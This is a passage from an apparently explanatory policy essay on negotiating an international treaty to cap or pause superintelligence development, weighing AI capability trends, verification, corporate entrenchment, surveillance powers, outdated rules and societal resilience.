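| The first country to build superintelligence can control it and dominate the rest | Almost unlimited | Leave the treaty, cheat or attack |
| Superintelligence brings large advantages but cannot overcome nuclear deterrence | Large but limited | Demand inspections or retaliate |
| Nobody can control superintelligence | None | Try to stop the project |

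James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, supports the second belief. He argues that even very capable AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, because the operation is too complex and nobody could test it in advance. A country with a large lead therefore still could not safely invade a nuclear rival. Karl Mueller adds that beliefs matter more than the technical facts, and advises the leading country not to oversell what its AI could do in war.

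*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book behind the second MIRI treaty text, defends the third belief. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, says a country that understood the danger would have no reason to rush ahead. This follows if every government agrees about the danger. A treaty would be fragile if the US government held the third belief and the Chinese government held the first, or vice versa.

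China would also value a lead differently because it is behind. A halt would stop the United States from extending its advantage but leave American companies with more chips and better models. Chinese officials could reasonably see that as an agreement to stay second. The United States could offer access to its models or computing power in return, though that would make it harder to win support for the treaty at home.

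In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir proposes giving up on a pause in favour of limits that help each country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force and keeping a crisis line open. These would be easier to negotiate. Downs and colleagues would point out that a rule every government already wants to follow changes little. Some governments may not want to require human authorisation, though, because an army can react faster without it.

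### A hundredfold in two years

METR also measures AI models' time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

If the trend held, the length of tasks a model can complete would double about 6.7 times over two years of negotiation, roughly a hundredfold increase. A model could then complete tasks that take a person well over a year of full-time work. Diplomats would be agreeing on rules for systems very different from those that existed when talks began.

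The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that no change of method moved the doubling time by more than 10 percent. A 10 percent error in the current doubling time would put the two-year increase between about 67-fold and 170-fold. The task lengths are less certain, and misjudging how long people need for a task could shift the estimates by a factor of 2.3.

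A task's difficulty for AI does not rise in proportion to its length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. The step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. However, most of this irregularity is in short tasks, so it gives negotiators little reason to worry less about models that can already complete day-long tasks.

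A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, and progress may be speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of that acceleration.

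At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a compute cap would be about nine times too loose after two years. The hundredfold figure is not an estimate of that gap. Negotiators could account for the improvement with a cap that falls by two-thirds every year unless the parties vote otherwise. That would work for about four years, after which the clusters inspectors needed to look for would be too small to find.

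Other parts of a treaty would go out of date more slowly. A chip factory takes years to build, and the right to enter a data centre is useful whatever the models inside can do. Rapid progress is therefore a strong objection to fixed technical limits but a weaker one to registers, inspections and a body that can change the limits.

A quick AI treaty would probably leave out the most difficult inspections, and would then be more likely to create false assurance. Talks on the 1963 test ban opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the treaty took effect on 10 October, less time than one doubling takes at today's rate. The negotiators had made agreement easier by leaving out underground tests, whose inspection had divided them for years. New START, which included inspections, took about twenty months from the first round of talks to entry into force.

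A temporary halt during the talks could reduce this conflict. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in late 1958 while they negotiated, and the pause lasted almost three years. But the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing, and two months later it exploded the largest bomb in history. An AI pause could end just as abruptly, and the first country to restart would have the advantage.

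No treaty design helps if a developer builds an uncontrollable system before governments sign. Waiting would also cause trouble if, in the meantime, companies trained models that could do most AI research, because a treaty would then need the more invasive limits on use that Scher and colleagues warned about.

### Who gains power?

The MIRI draft lets companies keep running their largest existing models, so its cap would protect those companies from newcomers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would keep their positions until the United States and China agreed to raise the cap. A small company with a better idea could not use it on a large scale.

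Vaynman and Volpe propose using the leading firms' power through an "AI cartel" of the most advanced states and companies. The cartel would set standards that make military AI easy to recognise, for example by requiring distinct hardware. Companies would join because governments would pay more for approved products and shut other firms out of valuable markets. These incentives might well make the cartel work, but they would also encourage its members to write standards that newcomers could not meet.

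Treaty design can limit this kind of entrenchment. Smaller countries could have votes, as they would in the sister text to the MIRI draft, and independent experts could set standards without the companies. Members could also guarantee other countries access to computing power and existing models. Each measure would make the treaty fairer, but the United States and China might be less willing to join if they had less control.

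New government powers are harder to avoid. Scher's 28 mechanisms include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, sting operations and lie detectors, although Scher acknowledges that some may prove undesirable. The number of people affected would depend on the definition of dangerous research. Scher's best estimate is tens of thousands, but a definition that included every software engineer would cover tens of millions. If algorithms kept improving, governments would face pressure to expand these powers. Ordinary home computers could eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues concede that monitoring them would be morally wrong.

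Their defence is that a race would leave the first superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This is reasonable if the treaty works, but if it fails, people could end up with both the surveillance and the superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, international oversight and transparency as safeguards. Congress could also make the new powers expire unless it renewed them. Some of the surveillance powers it granted after the attacks of September 2001 lapsed this way in 2020. An expiry date would not help people in China, where the government already has such powers.

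This objection is strong against any treaty that bans research, however well drafted, but much weaker against a register of chips, which would affect a few thousand data centres but would not affect most researchers.

### Rules that come too early

A 1961 UN drug treaty allows its lists to be updated by majority vote, but removing cannabis from the strictest category took nearly sixty years. Governments had put it there in 1961, in a category for substances they considered especially dangerous and of little medical value. In January 2019, World Health Organization experts recommended removing it, and the UN drug commission agreed in December 2020 by 27 votes to 25.

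An early AI rule could last too long in the same way. A cap might block a useful medical model because nobody foresaw the need for an exemption. Dario Amodei has warned that "overly prescriptive legislation" could turn into "safety theater", and prefers to start with transparency laws that would produce evidence for stricter ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replies that this is too slow by Amodei's own timeline, which puts powerful AI one or two years away.

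Treaty drafters can answer much of this objection by making rules expire unless the parties renew them, as Finke proposes, but expiry also helps a government that wants to race. The right choice depends on whether it would be worse to keep a cap too long, which could cause many deaths through delayed medical advances alone, or to end it too soon, which could allow a catastrophe.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favour reforming institutions and making society more resilient, and call resilience the most neglected defence. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming superintelligent. The three now expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will limit how fast it changes the world. Faster drug discovery, for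 example, does little for patients until clinical trials speed up too. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, which is another reason they favour resilience. They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but criticise people who treat slowing AI as the main way to keep society safe.

Resilience has a practical advantage over a treaty because a government can start building it without anyone else's consent. A hospital with better-protected computers is safer whether the attacker's model came from California, China or a criminal group. Resilience also helps if a treaty fails or someone cheats.

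Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience would be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may remain much cheaper than the defences against them. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the better tools first. Resilience also seems a poor answer to a superintelligence that nobody can control, which is the danger a ban is meant to prevent.

Kapoor and colleagues make a strong case for spending much more on resilience now, with or without a treaty. Their case against relying mainly on slower AI development depends on human institutions remaining a bottleneck. If AI could work around those institutions, resilience would give governments some time, but they would still need a way to stop the most dangerous training runs.
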